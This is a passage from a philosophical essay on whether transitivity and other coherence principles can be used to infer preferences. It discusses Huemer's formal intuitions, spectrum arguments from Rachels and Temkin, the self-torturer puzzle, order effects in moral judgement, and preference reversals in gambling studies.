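It is hard to see how any of these principles could help someone reproduce, flatter a culture or serve anyone's interests. Huemer also doubts that people accept them by running through typical examples. People seem to see why the principles must hold, given what "better than" or "permissible" means. His evidence is how people respond to counterexamples. People who hear about the two assassins drop the general claim about causes, but many who hear the philosopher Stuart Rachels's proposed counterexample to transitivity call it a paradox, as if the example must be flawed.

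Of the axioms that observers use to infer preferences, only transitivity is on the list, so the argument doesn't automatically extend to the others. Completeness, for example, seems to fail the test about counterexamples, since few people would call it a paradox that someone can't rank the pyramids against the panda.

Huemer concedes that formal intuitions can't generate a substantive ethics by themselves, but he thinks they can still count against some widely shared convictions.

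### Two wrongs that help everyone

Huemer's main example concerns deontology, the family of moral views on which some acts are wrong even when they would have the best consequences. Most people, for instance, would condemn a doctor who killed one healthy patient and used the organs to save five others. In *A Paradox for Weak Deontology*, Huemer (2009) considers a modest version of deontology, on which some ways of harming a person are wrong even if they bring a somewhat greater benefit to someone else.

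Mary works in a prison where machines are giving electric shocks to two innocent prisoners, Ann and Ben. She can't switch the machines off, but she can turn two dials. The first raises Ann's pain by one unit and lowers Ben's by two. The second raises Ben's by one and lowers Ann's by two. If both start at 3, turning the first dial leaves Ann at 4 and Ben at 1, and then turning the second leaves them both at 2.

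| Mary's act | Effect on Ann | Effect on Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Turns the first dial | −1 | +2 |
| Turns the second dial | +2 | −1 |
| Turns both | +1 | +1 |

If weak deontology is true, it seems wrong for Mary to turn the first dial, because she would be increasing the torture of an innocent person for someone else's benefit. Once she has turned it, turning the second seems wrong for the same reason, because Ben is innocent too. According to a formal principle close to the fourth on Huemer's list, if it is wrong to do one thing, and wrong to do another given that one does the first, then it is wrong to do both. So Mary must not turn both dials. But turning both helps Ann and Ben and harms nobody else, so it would be absurd to forbid it. Huemer suggests giving up weak deontology.

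A deontologist might appeal to consent, since Ann and Ben would presumably both agree to the pair of adjustments. The economist Bryan Caplan suggested this, and Huemer replied in 2021 that Ann might prefer both adjustments to neither but still agree only to the one that helps her. In the 2009 paper he compares her to a mugging victim who would rather be punched than shot but consents to neither. If Ben takes the same attitude, a theory based on consent forbids Mary to turn either dial, which leaves both prisoners worse off.

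Another defence is that the second dial makes up for the harm done by the first. Huemer responds with a version in which Mary turns only the first dial and quits her job. Ten years later, in another prison, she meets Ann and Ben in the same situation and turns only the second. He expects deontologists to condemn both acts, and he thinks they should also do so if the gap is one second. But with a short gap, Mary may turn the first dial only because she is about to turn the second, and that may matter to deontologists. She would then never have been willing to leave Ann worse off, whereas the Mary who quit her job was. Huemer stipulates that his Mary would turn each dial regardless of the other, and a deontologist could condemn her while excusing a Mary who would turn the first only if she could also turn the second. Huemer would answer that Ben's right not to suffer more pain is the same whatever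 Mary intends, and that doing someone a favour doesn't entitle you to punch him on the nose afterwards. The comparison is imperfect, because the punch plays no part in helping anyone.

Even someone who trusts the formal principle completely must still decide which of three substantive judgements to reject: that turning the first dial is wrong, that turning the second is then wrong too, and that turning both is not wrong. Huemer keeps the last and rejects the other two, but the principle is equally consistent with forbidding Mary to touch the dials. He needs a judgement about a particular case to rule that out. His argument therefore sets a formal principle and one substantive judgement against two others. Nora's friend is in a similar position with the three cities.

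### Does freedom from bias make a principle reliable?

Huemer's case for formal principles rests largely on their freedom from the usual biases. Freedom from bias removes one reason to distrust a source, but it doesn't show that the source is more reliable than chance. The result of a fair coin toss isn't biased by culture, emotion or self-interest either, yet it is no guide to right and wrong. In *Moral Intuitions, Reliability and Disagreement*, Killoren (2010) uses a coin toss as the baseline that moral intuition has to beat.

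Huemer also thinks an intuition deserves some trust until there is a reason to doubt it, so one that escapes all four doubts keeps that trust. He adds that formal principles support one another and that people seem to grasp why they are true. Killoren's paper contains a warning about that last point, though it concerns moral intuitions in general. Any process that produces intuitions will produce ones that seem plausible, because having an intuition means finding something plausible. Their plausibility is therefore no evidence that the process is reliable.

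An abstract, general principle can seem obvious and still be false, even when no instinct or custom could have made people favour it. Huemer mentions an example from mathematics, though for a different purpose. Most people who think about sets find it obvious that for any property, there is a set of exactly the things that have it. But there can be no set of exactly the things that are not members of themselves, because such a set would be a member of itself if and only if it were not. Mathematicians call this Russell's paradox, and they gave up the principle because of it.

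Calling a counterexample a paradox shows that people hold a principle firmly, but the principle may still be false. Economists still speak of the Allais paradox, though Allais himself saw it as evidence against the independence axiom. Huemer can reply that an occasional failure doesn't make formal intuitions untrustworthy. In set theory, mathematicians replaced a false principle about which sets exist with restricted versions that allow most of the sets anyone wanted. Transitivity might also need an exception somewhere and still be a good guide to Nora's preferences among holidays.

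### Are the six principles formal, and are they true?

The fourth principle on the list is false as it stands, as Huemer's own counterexample shows. Sam has to defuse a bomb by cutting a red wire and a blue wire at the same time. If he cuts only one, the bomb will kill him and several bystanders. Cutting either wire alone would be wrong, but cutting both would not. In his 2009 paper, Huemer therefore adds the condition that the second act must be wrong given that one does the first. Cutting the blue wire is obligatory if Sam is cutting the red one, so the revised principle doesn't apply to him.

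The correction is easy to accept, and nobody would call Sam's situation a paradox. But one of six hand-picked formal intuitions still had the very fault that formal intuitions are meant to avoid. That intuition seemed true because the examples that come to mind, such as a theft and a lie, don't interact the way the wires do. An undated later summary by Huemer still includes the uncorrected version.

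The fifth principle has a different problem. An egalitarian may think that giving more happiness to the happiest person in a very unequal society makes things worse, although the happiness is valuable and nobody loses any. The fifth principle implies that the society must be better, which contradicts this substantive view about equality unless the extra inequality counts as something bad that came with the happiness. If it does count, the principle is consistent with the egalitarian's view, but the egalitarian learns nothing from it. As with the handsome chair that spoils a room, someone has to decide what is good or bad before the principle can be of any use.

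The first three principles are easier to defend, because none of them depends on what is good and none has a counterexample as simple as Sam's. The sixth looks like little more than a rule against letting a common background affect a comparison. Formal principles therefore differ too much for the label "formal" to settle how much trust each one deserves. We have to assess them separately, partly by testing them against hard cases.

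### Can cases distort principles?

A general principle is a useful check on judgements about cases only if people have some independent reason to believe it. If they choose a principle to fit judgements they have already made, any errors in those judgements will carry over to the principle.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found signs that the order in which professional philosophers read two cases affects their moral judgements. In both cases, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In Switch, you can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Push, you can stop it only by pushing a man into its path. People who read Push first tend to condemn both actions, while people who read Switch first often approve of flipping the switch but still condemn the push.

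Later in the questionnaire, when all the participants had read the same cases, they considered the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. This would justify treating Switch and Push differently. Of the philosophers who had read Switch first, 62 per cent endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46 per cent of those who had read Push first. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports a much larger gap when the experimenters also varied the order of a second pair of cases, about moral luck. In one arrangement 70 per cent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine, and in the other 28 per cent did. Specialists with a doctorate and a background in ethics did little better, at 62 and 29 per cent.

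Schwitzgebel's explanation is that the order of the cases influenced some philosophers' verdicts, and that they then picked a principle to match. Jeremy Pierce, commenting on the article, objected that working out principles from judgements about cases is the right way to do ethics, and that Schwitzgebel was treating it as a fallacy. Schwitzgebel replied that a principle chosen this way could still be true. But if philosophers change their principles because of something they would dismiss as irrelevant, a steady commitment to those principles can't be guiding their verdicts.

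A larger experiment, reported in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), gave weaker results. Its participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Order again had a large effect on judgements about cases. Participants gave Push and Switch the same rating 24 per cent of the time when Switch came first and 45 per cent of the time when Push did. Philosophers were about as susceptible as the others, and making participants pause to reflect didn't help. But the effect on endorsement of the doctrine of double effect had disappeared. Among philosophers, 59 per cent endorsed it after reading Switch first and 62 per cent after reading the other case first. Only 66 philosophers had taken part under conditions close to the original ones, too few to show whether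 the earlier result was a fluke.

The experiment did find that cases influenced participants' views on a different principle. Some participants read Push, and others read a version in which the man falls through a trapdoor when someone pulls a lever. They were later asked whether harming one person to help several is better or worse when done face to face. Of the philosophers who had read about the trapdoor, 32 per cent said it was better, against 22 per cent of those who had read about the push. So there is decent evidence that cases can shift philosophers' principles, but less strongly and dependably than they shift their verdicts.

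None of this is direct evidence against transitivity, because Schwitzgebel and Cushman didn't ask whether "better than" is transitive. The doctrine of double effect evaluates a way of killing, so it is a substantive, mid-level principle of the kind Huemer already distrusts. Dabbagh (2021) describes a broader argument by Walter Sinnott-Armstrong that, because presentation affects moral intuitions, nobody is justified in relying on one without further support. If he is right, formal intuitions need support too, though the experiments give no reason to think that presentation would affect them as easily.

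### The case for particular judgements

Other philosophers have used similar experiments to argue against particular judgements directly. The psychologist Joshua Greene and colleagues found that people's verdicts on cases like Push depend partly on whether the killer uses personal force. Greene considers personal force morally irrelevant, and concludes that the verdict against pushing is suspect.

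Königs (2020), in *Experimental ethics, intuitions, and morally irrelevant factors*, points out that the experiment doesn't show which verdict to change. If personal force is irrelevant, it can't justify condemning the push while approving of the switch. But the approval depends on the absence of force as much as the condemnation depends on its presence. To choose between the verdicts, Greene needs a further reason to trust one more than the other.

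Greene's argument also depends on how intuitions are ranked, since the claim that force is irrelevant is a general intuition. Königs distinguishes three views, on which general intuitions could outrank intuitions about cases, be on a par with them, or rank below them. If intuitions about cases come first, the argument fails, because the verdict about the push outranks the claim that force doesn't matter. If general intuitions come first, the argument achieves little, because a deontologist who accepts that ranking will already have based her theory on general principles about rights or duties. She needn't worry much about what triggers her reactions to cases involving boxcars. Experiments of this kind therefore can't show that general intuitions deserve priority, because any argument from them already needs some assumption about the ranking.

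Even Frances Kamm, the best-known defender of putting cases first, accepts that a principle which fits all the cases must also express some plausible value when considered by itself. But there are good reasons to start with cases, as she does. A judgement about a particular case refuted the general claim about causes, and another refuted Huemer's fourth principle. People can correct overgeneralisations in this way only if their judgements about cases are sometimes more reliable than the principles.

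A judgement isn't discredited just because it came from an emotion. Killoren argues that an emotion could reveal that an act is wrong without making it wrong, just as a thermometer reveals the temperature without making anything hot. A better argument against trusting emotions is that they often mislead. Many people feel disgusted when they watch open-heart surgery, though the surgeon is doing nothing wrong. But they don't usually conclude that the surgeon is acting wrongly, as they do about the man who pushes someone off a bridge. The two reactions must differ somehow, and that difference might make one of them informative.

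Some particular judgements are also about as safe from all of Huemer's doubts as transitivity is. Almost everyone is at least as sure that it is wrong to torture people for fun as that "better than" is transitive. Huemer agrees that this judgement is not suspect and doesn't claim that only formal intuitions are reliable. Reliable judgements about cases can therefore outweigh a formal principle, or at least an argument built on one. For example, Huemer himself, in his exchange with Caplan, defended calling a moderate form of deontology the "least bad" theory, despite the case of Mary and her dials. He writes elsewhere that on some days he sympathises with the formal case for utilitarianism, until he remembers the doctor who kills one patient to save five.

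## Do long chains of small trade-offs refute transitivity?

Stuart Rachels's counterexample to transitivity relies only on judgements that most people share. Most people would accept very slightly less intense pleasure if it lasted twice as long, so they would prefer two years at 99 per cent of the intensity of ecstasy to one year of ecstasy. For the same reason, they would prefer four years at about 98 per cent to those two, and eight years at about 97 per cent to those four. If each step doubles the duration and cuts the intensity by 1 per cent, then after 459 steps the pleasure lasts for more than 10¹³⁸ years but is less than a hundredth as intense as ecstasy, perhaps about as nice as a sip of lukewarm tea. Many people would still choose the year of ecstasy over this.

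These judgements conflict with transitivity, because the following claims can't all be true:

- Every step in the chain is an improvement.
- The last pleasure is worse than the first.
- "Better than" is transitive.

If "better than" is transitive, a chain of improvements must end with something better than it started with. Three claims are therefore inconsistent: "better than" is transitive, each step in the chain is an improvement, and the last item is not better than the first. Anyone who gives up one of them can keep the other two.

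Philosophers call this a spectrum argument. Rachels devised the first one against transitivity in 1993, prompted by an article by Larry Temkin. In *Rethinking the Good* (2014), Temkin describes a version about pain that he has tried on thousands of people. He asks whether they would rather have a certain pain or a slightly milder one that lasts two, three or five times as long. He then asks them to compare two very long lives, one with fifteen mosquito bites a month and two years of torture, and the other with sixteen bites a month and no torture. Temkin estimates that over 95 per cent choose the shorter pain in the first case and the extra bite in the second. His estimate comes from shows of hands at lectures, so the exact figure is unreliable, but both judgements are clearly common. A chain of pains, each slightly milder and much longer than the one before, connects the torture to the extra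 bite.

The steps must not shrink along the way. If the first step cut the intensity by 1 per cent, the next by half a per cent, the next by a quarter, and so on, the total cut would never reach 2 per cent. Every step could then be an improvement without the pleasure ever becoming mild. In *Defending transitivity against Zeno's paradox* (2003), Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve objected that Rachels and Temkin's statement of the argument was a version of Zeno's paradox, in which Achilles keeps gaining on a tortoise and seems never to catch it. A constant cut of 1 per cent avoids the problem.

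### The self-torturer

Rachels and Temkin ask which experiences are better, while the philosopher Warren Quinn described a similar chain in one person's preferences in *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (2012), first published in 1990. A woman we can call Alice wears a device that passes an electric current through her body. Its dial runs from 0 (off) to 1,000. Once a week she may turn it up by one setting for $10,000, but she can never turn it back down. She can't feel any difference between neighbouring settings, so every week she seems to have a good reason to turn it up. At setting 1,000 she has $10 million and is in so much pain that she would gladly give back all the money to return to 0. Quinn thought most people were in a similar position, since they like to eat but also care about their appearance.

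Voorhoeve and Binmore (2006), in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, argue that Quinn's description contradicts itself. Suppose Alice tries each setting many times and records how it feels. If every setting produced the same pattern of reports as the one before, setting 1,000 would produce the same reports as setting 0 and wouldn't hurt. So some steps must change how she feels, even if she can't detect the change by comparing neighbouring settings. For example, she might feel slight discomfort 18 per cent of the time at setting 10 and 19 per cent of the time at setting 11.

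Quinn's puzzle survives in a weaker form, suggested by the philosopher Erik Carlson, in which each step hurts very slightly more and $10,000 still seems well worth it. Arithmetic suggests that Alice is making a mistake here. If she would pay $10 million to undo 1,000 steps, the average step must add pain that she would pay at least $10,000 to avoid. But this assumes that the pain at each setting has a fixed price for her, which someone who rejects transitivity would deny.

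Voorhoeve and Binmore think Alice is using a shortcut that the psychologist Amos Tversky and the economist Ariel Rubinstein studied. When two options differ slightly in one respect and clearly in another, people often ignore the slight difference. For example, an employer might score applicants for intelligence and experience, giving Xavier 2 and 6, Yasmin 3 and 4, and Zoe 4 and 2. The employer ignores differences of one point, and goes by intelligence when applicants differ by more than that on both scores. Xavier beats Yasmin and Yasmin beats Zoe on experience, but Zoe beats Xavier on intelligence. In the same way, Alice ignores the difference in pain when she compares neighbouring settings, but not when she compares setting 1,000 with setting 0.

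They recommend that she instead compare each setting with setting 0 and put a price on the difference, taking the settings in an order that keeps similar ones apart. This gives each setting a single number, so the resulting ranking must be transitive, and its transitivity is no evidence that it captures what she really wants. They also suggest repeating the exercise with other baselines, such as setting 1,000, which is a better test. But they exclude any presentation that would tempt her to use the shortcut, which rules out comparisons between neighbouring settings, the ones in dispute.

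Voorhoeve's *Heuristics and biases in a purported counter-example* uses the same diagnosis, along with research on how people evaluate episodes of pain, to cast doubt on the judgements behind Rachels and Temkin's argument. But someone who multiplied intensity by duration would also approve of every step in the chain of pleasures, because two years at intensity 99 come to 198 and one year at 100 comes to only 100. People may ignore the small loss of intensity to save effort and still be right that the extra year outweighs it.

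### Can the basis of comparison change?

Temkin thinks different factors may matter in different comparisons. When two pains are almost equally intense, the longer one is worse, but duration hardly matters when one is torture and the other an itch. He calls this view essentially comparative. On this view, how good or bad something is can depend on what it is compared with, so there is no reason to expect a single consistent ranking. Rachels (1998) bases his counterexamples on a related idea, that pleasures or pains of enormously different intensity differ in kind.

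Muñoz (2022), in *Sources of transitivity*, shows that cycles can also arise when each option keeps the same value throughout, as long as that value has several dimensions. Nora might score her three cities like this, with 3 as the best score:

| City | Cost | Walking | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiff | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Bangkok | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Amsterdam | 1 | 3 | 2 |

If she prefers whichever city is better on more dimensions, she prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, Bangkok to Amsterdam, and Amsterdam to Cardiff, which is the cycle she started with. Her rule is equivalent to a majority vote with one vote per dimension. It is a poor way to choose a holiday, as Muñoz would agree, because it ignores how much better a city is on each dimension. She would still choose Amsterdam over Cardiff if Cardiff were free and Amsterdam cost a year's salary.

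He suggests a more plausible rule for spectrum arguments. If two options are far apart in quality, the higher-quality one is better, and otherwise the one with the greater total is better. If a gap of 90 points in intensity counts as far apart, this rule ranks an extremely long pleasure of intensity 50 above the year of ecstasy at 100. It also ranks the last pleasure, of intensity 1, above the one at 50, and the year of ecstasy above the last pleasure.

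This is very close to the employer's rule. Voorhoeve and Binmore consider it a shortcut that goes wrong in unusual cases, while Muñoz considers it a possible account of what makes one thing better than another. Someone who follows the rule will make the same choices whichever view is right, so an observer who sees only the choices can't tell whether to correct them.

The economist and philosopher John Broome thinks cycles are impossible because of what comparatives mean. Anyone who denies that "taller than" is transitive doesn't understand the word "taller", and Broome holds that "better than" works the same way. Temkin replies that people can define "better" so that it must be transitive, but that definitions can't settle his question of which option there is most reason to rank higher.

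Not every relation that sounds like a comparative is transitive. Handfield (2016), in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, invents a counterexample. The taller of two people is "more ertnog" if their heights differ by at least two inches, and otherwise the heavier one is. This relation can easily form cycles. Broome could answer that "more ertnog" isn't a real comparative, because nobody is ertnog to any degree. But that answer supports the transitivity of "better" only if options have degrees of goodness the way people have heights, which Temkin doubts. Broome's claim is also about the word "better", not about what people want. *Better than* (2019) defends the view that "better than" has no cycles even if rational preferences sometimes do.

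### Keeping the menu fixed

Handfield argues that transitivity can hold even if Temkin is right that an option's value depends on which alternatives are available. A fair test would then have to keep the set of available options fixed, but Temkin's examples compare each pair of options when only that pair is available. If all the options were available at once, their ranking might be transitive. Handfield thinks transitivity within a fixed set is the kind that matters for choice, because it guarantees that at least one available option is no worse than any other.

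Handfield's proposal saves transitivity by allowing violations of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, so rankings can change with the menu. Transitivity saved this way is much less useful to Nora's friend, who asked about the cities two at a time and wants to know which one Nora would pick from all three. Nora's answers about pairs don't settle that, even if her ranking of the full menu is orderly. The friend needed both principles to infer Nora's favourite from those answers. Without independence, she would do better to show Nora all three cities and let her choose.

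### Does giving up transitivity help?

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, Nebel (2018) argues that people who give up transitivity to keep the other two claims face a worse problem. His version of the chain adds a year of agony to every life. The first life also has three years of ecstasy, which we can assume exactly offset the agony, so it is neither good nor bad overall. After three doublings, a life has 24 years of pleasure almost as intense and still only one year of agony, which seems good. Each later life is supposed to be better than the one before, so they must all be good, including the last, which has about 100 million years of mild pleasure. But the first life is supposed to be better than the last, so it must be good too, which contradicts the assumption that it is neither good nor bad.

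Nebel relies on the principle that anything better than a good thing is itself good, rather than on transitivity. Temkin rejects the same principle for hairiness, because he thinks a head with a large bald spot might be hairier than a hairy head without being hairy. He could also reply that "good" just means "better than nothing". Nebel's principle would then be a special case of transitivity: if one life is better than another, and that one is better than nothing, then the first is better than nothing. Someone who doubts transitivity could reject this special case too, but they would have to accept the implausible result that Nora might want to go to Cardiff, prefer Bangkok to Cardiff, and yet not want to go to Bangkok. Nebel doubts that anyone could have all three attitudes.

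Pummer (2017), in *Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity*, gives a similar argument that doesn't mention good or bad. He takes two years of torture as a fixed benchmark. Three years of torture is worse. If some period of pain is worse than the benchmark, then surely a much longer period of very slightly milder pain is also worse than the benchmark. Repeating this step enough times implies that some number of years with a sore hangnail is worse than two years of torture. Every comparison is with the benchmark, so the argument doesn't need transitivity.

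People who give up transitivity because they can't accept this conclusion must therefore also deny that extra time always makes up for a slight drop in intensity when both pains are compared with torture. Temkin can deny it, because on his view duration counts for less as the pain gets further from torture. But then, at some point in the chain, a barely noticeable drop in intensity would matter more than any amount of extra time. Most people find that hard to believe when they compare neighbouring pains directly, and only slightly easier when they compare both with torture. Pummer concludes that spectrum arguments give at most a weak reason to reject transitivity. That seems right, because the judgements in the chain are each plausible but hard to accept together, even without transitivity.

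Temkin no longer claims that transitivity is false. He compares himself to a juggler who has to let one of several precious balls fall and can't bear to lose any of them. The philosopher Oscar Horta objects that giving up transitivity doesn't solve the problem, because it makes it harder to say which option in the chain to choose. Temkin (2014) answers in *Reply to Horta* that a conclusion may be true even if it is unhelpful.

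### Torture and dust specks

Another possibility is that the last pleasure is better than the first, and people can't see this because they can't imagine such a long time. A million years and a billion years feel much the same, though the second is a thousand times longer. The universe is only about 14 billion years old, so nobody's feelings about 10¹³⁸ years deserve much trust. Pummer lists several philosophers who distrust judgements about very large numbers, including Broome and Huemer.

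The numbers can be smaller if the steps are bigger. In Nebel's retelling, Rachels's chain has only 25 doublings and ends at about 34 million years. But reducing ecstasy to a hundredth of its intensity in 25 equal steps means cutting it by about 17 per cent each time, and some people would not call that a slight reduction.

Some cycles involve no large numbers, so doubts about enormous numbers can't explain them. Muñoz discusses Temkin's own decision about whether to buy a fireplace. Temkin thought that an $800 fireplace was worth the money and that a slightly better one was worth another $300, but that $1,100 was too much to spend on any fireplace.

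Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, used a chain like Rachels's to overrule a strong intuition. In 2007 he asked his readers which was worse, one person being tortured for fifty years or an enormous number of people each getting a speck of dust in their eye. The number was a tower of powers of three more than seven trillion levels high. Most people initially think the torture is worse, but Yudkowsky would choose it over the dust specks. In a follow-up essay, he argued that it is better for one person to be tortured for fifty years than for 10¹⁰⁰ people each to be tortured for one second less. If each further step makes the harm a little smaller and multiplies the number of victims by 10¹⁰⁰, the harm eventually shrinks to a dust speck.

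Temkin uses a similar case to support the opposite conclusion. He thinks no number of people each enjoying one lick of a lollipop could make up for an innocent person's years of agony. Both men see that the judgements conflict, and each gives up a different one. Yudkowsky's case also requires that tiny harms to different people add up as harms to one person do, an assumption Rachels's case doesn't need. One could accept that enough years of a sore hangnail would be worse for Alice than two years of torture, and still reject this assumption because no one person suffers all the specks.

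### Where might the chain break?

If the judgement about the two ends is right and "better than" is transitive, at least one step in the chain is not an improvement, though it may be hard to find. Removing a single hair never seems to make anyone bald, but removing them all does. Nebel tentatively suggests that "better than" is vague in the same way. On some theories of vagueness, one particular step is not an improvement, but nobody can know which. On others, it is false that every step is an improvement, though no particular step is definitely the one that fails.

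This would explain why every step looks fine on its own. It doesn't explain the fireplace, because that cycle has only three options and no long series of tiny changes. Pummer also points out that nobody who understands the word "bald" would say that a man with a single hair isn't bald, but some people who understand "worse" accept that enough years with a hangnail are worse than torture. Vagueness therefore doesn't show that the mistake lies in one of the steps.

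Alternatively, some neighbours may have no ranking at all, like the pyramids and the panda. Transitivity then doesn't imply a ranking of the two ends, because not every step in the chain is an improvement. Handfield thinks philosophers who accept Temkin's view of value should prefer this to cycles, since many of them already accept that some things can't be ranked. Someone trying to infer preferences would then give up completeness instead of transitivity.

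Nebel objects that a good life must be better than one that isn't good. If so, each life that follows a good one in his chain must also be good, even when the two can't be ranked, because otherwise it would be worse than the life before it. But someone who accepts gaps can question this principle. A mildly pleasant week is good. A week of great joy and great misery may be neither better nor worse than a week of dreamless sleep, so it may not be good overall. Yet it isn't obvious that the mildly pleasant week is better than the week of joy and misery.

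Suppose, finally, that someone accepts transitivity and can rank every pleasure in the chain. There are still many rankings to choose from. If the value of a pleasure is its intensity multiplied by its duration in years, every step is an improvement and the last pleasure is the best. If extra years gradually lose their value, the formula might instead be

value = intensity × years ÷ (years + 1)

The year of ecstasy then scores 50, and the scores rise to about 92.7 for the pleasure that lasts 64 years. After that, every step lowers the score, and the last pleasure scores about 1. If we replace the 1 in the formula with 10, so that extra years lose their value more slowly, the best pleasure lasts 512 years.

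Each of these rankings is transitive, and each has an implication that many people would reject. If we simply multiply intensity by duration, the lukewarm tea ranks above the ecstasy. With the formula above, stretching 64 years of pleasure to 64 million at the same intensity makes it less than 2 per cent better, which Pummer would find very hard to believe. To choose between the rankings, we have to decide how much the extra years are worth, which transitivity doesn't determine.

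## Does an argument about moral truth carry over to what a person wants?

Huemer and Temkin ask what is really better or worse, while Nora's friend asks what Nora wants. If Nora wants to go to Cardiff and her friend books Amsterdam, the friend has got her preference wrong, even if Amsterdam is the better city. Transitivity could therefore be an excellent guide to what is better and still be little help in working out what Nora wants.

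Huemer assumes moral realism, the view that moral facts hold whatever anyone thinks or feels, and his argument depends on it. For him, a bias is an influence that leads intuitions away from those facts. He accepts that people who don't believe in such facts can't dismiss widespread attitudes as biases. A relativist, for whom each society's norms determine what is right there, can say that polygamy is right in some societies and wrong in others. A subjectivist, for whom morality depends on a person's own attitudes, should adopt the consistent set of views closest to the attitudes she already has. Huemer thinks this would leave most people with something close to conventional morality, whereas he would probably reject most conventional sexual morality as prejudice.

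The friend is in much the same position as the subjectivist. People like sugar partly because it helped their ancestors survive, and Nora may like Cardiff because her family went there every summer. Neither explanation shows that the liking isn't real. Huemer himself says that likes and dislikes, unlike intuitions, can't be true or false. Some preferences do depend on beliefs that can be false. If Nora avoids Bangkok only because a newspaper convinced her that it is dangerous, the friend can reasonably ask whether the newspaper was right. But if she simply dislikes heat, her dislike can't be mistaken in that way.

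Without realism, the friend loses the most useful part of Huemer's method, the tests for bias that were supposed to help decide which of Nora's three preferences to give up. Anyone who accepts transitivity can see that she has to give up one. The subjectivist's rule, to change as little as possible, is also niplav's rule for repairing preferences, and it leaves a three-way tie between the cities.

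### Predictions and commitments

*When do intuitions need to be reliable?* separates two things people may mean when they call something intuitive. A chess grandmaster who feels that White is winning is making a prediction, which deserves trust because grandmasters have analysed a huge number of positions and learned from wins and losses when they were right. A beginner's feeling about the same position deserves very little trust. But someone who finds it intuitive that a statement and its negation can't both be true may just be expressing how compelling they find the principle. According to the essay, it makes no sense to ask how reliable that expression is. For a moral realist, a moral intuition is supposed to be both kinds at once, because finding a moral principle compelling is a sign that it is true.

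Suppose Nora says that transitivity seems obviously right. She may be predicting that she would change one of her three choices if she thought about them together, which the friend can test by showing her the cycle. Or she may be saying that she wants her preferences to be transitive and considers a cycle something to fix. That is one of her own attitudes, like her fondness for Amsterdam, so the friend should take it into account too. How much it counts depends on how much Nora cares about being consistent, not on Huemer's reasons for trusting formal intuitions.

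If only the friend finds transitivity compelling, there is even less reason to use it to infer what Nora wants. The friend may still predict that Nora would accept it on reflection, but the friend's own commitment to consistency is not evidence of what she wants.

A commenter on the essay suggests that some intuitions are really about the meanings of words. Broome's claim that "better than" must be transitive could be one of these. Nora might accept the claim and stop saying that each city is better than the next, but still choose between them in a circle.

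### What is the friend trying to find out?

"What Nora wants" can mean at least four things, and coherence plays a different part in each.

The friend might mean what Nora would choose if someone offered her the cities today. People can be disposed to choose in a circle, so this definition doesn't require coherence. If Nora would swap Cardiff for Amsterdam, Amsterdam for Bangkok, and Bangkok for Cardiff, a friend who "corrects" one of the swaps describes her wrongly. Assuming transitivity could still help the friend predict choices Nora hasn't made yet, or spot an answer that was a slip or random noise. This works only if people like Nora usually choose transitively, which is a question of fact.

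The friend might instead mean what Nora would endorse after thinking it over. Coherence is then evidence of what Nora wants if reflection tends to make people more coherent, which experiments on reconsidered choices can test. The friend could also make coherence part of the definition by refusing to count Nora's reflection as finished until the cycle is gone. But Nora might think for years and keep all three preferences, and then nothing would fit the definition. On this account, where a preference came from can matter, but Nora decides which origins count. If she learns that she prefers Cardiff because her parents did, she may be pleased, or she may decide to stop copying them.

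The friend might instead want to know what would be good for Nora. Huemer's argument carries over best to this question. If what is good for her doesn't depend on her attitudes, then her preferences are only evidence about it, and evolution or advertising can mislead her. If "better for Nora" is also transitive, coherence is part of its definition, and a cycle in Nora's preferences is evidence that at least one of them is a bad guide to what is good for her. The philosopher Daniel Hausman holds a view of this kind. He thinks people's preferences are a useful guide to what is good for them when those preferences are self-interested, well informed and free of distortion, but that satisfying them is not what makes people's lives go well. A holiday that would be good for Nora may still not be the one she wants.

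Finally, Nora may have had no ranking of the cities until the friend asked, and may have made one up to answer. In that case, coherent answers are not evidence of an earlier ranking, because the questions may have produced the coherence. The friend can still require coherence when she helps Nora form a preference, but then she is imposing it on the result.

### Preferences that depend on the question

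The best-known evidence that people construct preferences as they answer comes from studies of gambling. In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (1971), the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported three experiments with pairs of bets, in which one bet had a better chance of winning and the other had a bigger prize. People chose between the two, and later put a price on each bet separately. Those who had chosen the bet with the better chance often put a higher price on the one with the bigger prize.

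Suppose Tom chooses a 90 per cent chance of £10 over a 20 per cent chance of £45. Later, he prices the safer bet at £8 and the riskier bet at £12. If each price is what the bet is worth to him, he likes the riskier bet as much as £12, prefers £12 to £8, and likes £8 as much as the safer bet. Transitivity then implies that he prefers the riskier bet, but he chose the safer one. An observer could conclude that Tom's preferences are intransitive, or that choosing and pricing measure different things.

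Lichtenstein and Slovic attributed the reversals to differences in how people price bets and choose between them. People who price a bet start from the prize and adjust downwards for the chance of losing. When they choose between bets, they have no such starting point, so the prize matters less. Lichtenstein and Slovic added that "one need not call this behavior irrational". *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports the same pattern among casino customers in Las Vegas, so it was not limited to the laboratory.

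Slovic (1995) asks in *The construction of preference* in what sense preferences exist if different ways of asking about them produce different orderings. The question is awkward for anyone who relies on coherence. Tom could be perfectly consistent both in choosing between a hundred pairs of bets and in pricing each bet, and the ranking from his choices could still differ from the ranking from his prices. Both would satisfy transitivity, so transitivity would give an observer no reason to favor one over the other.

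Even a preference that Tom has worked out carefully may not last. Simon et al. (2008) found that people's preferences shifted while they were making a decision, then returned to where they had started. The shift had disappeared a week later in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. They suggest that people construct preferences for the decision at hand and aren't bound by them afterwards. If Nora reasons her way to a consistent ranking over lunch, the friend should probably ask again before paying for the flights.

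These results don't show that people construct all their preferences from nothing. Tom would take £12 over £8 however anyone asked him, and Nora would rather visit any of the three cities than spend the week in hospital. How the question is asked matters most when each option is better in some respect and the person has no settled way of weighing those advantages.

### Is there a rational agent inside?

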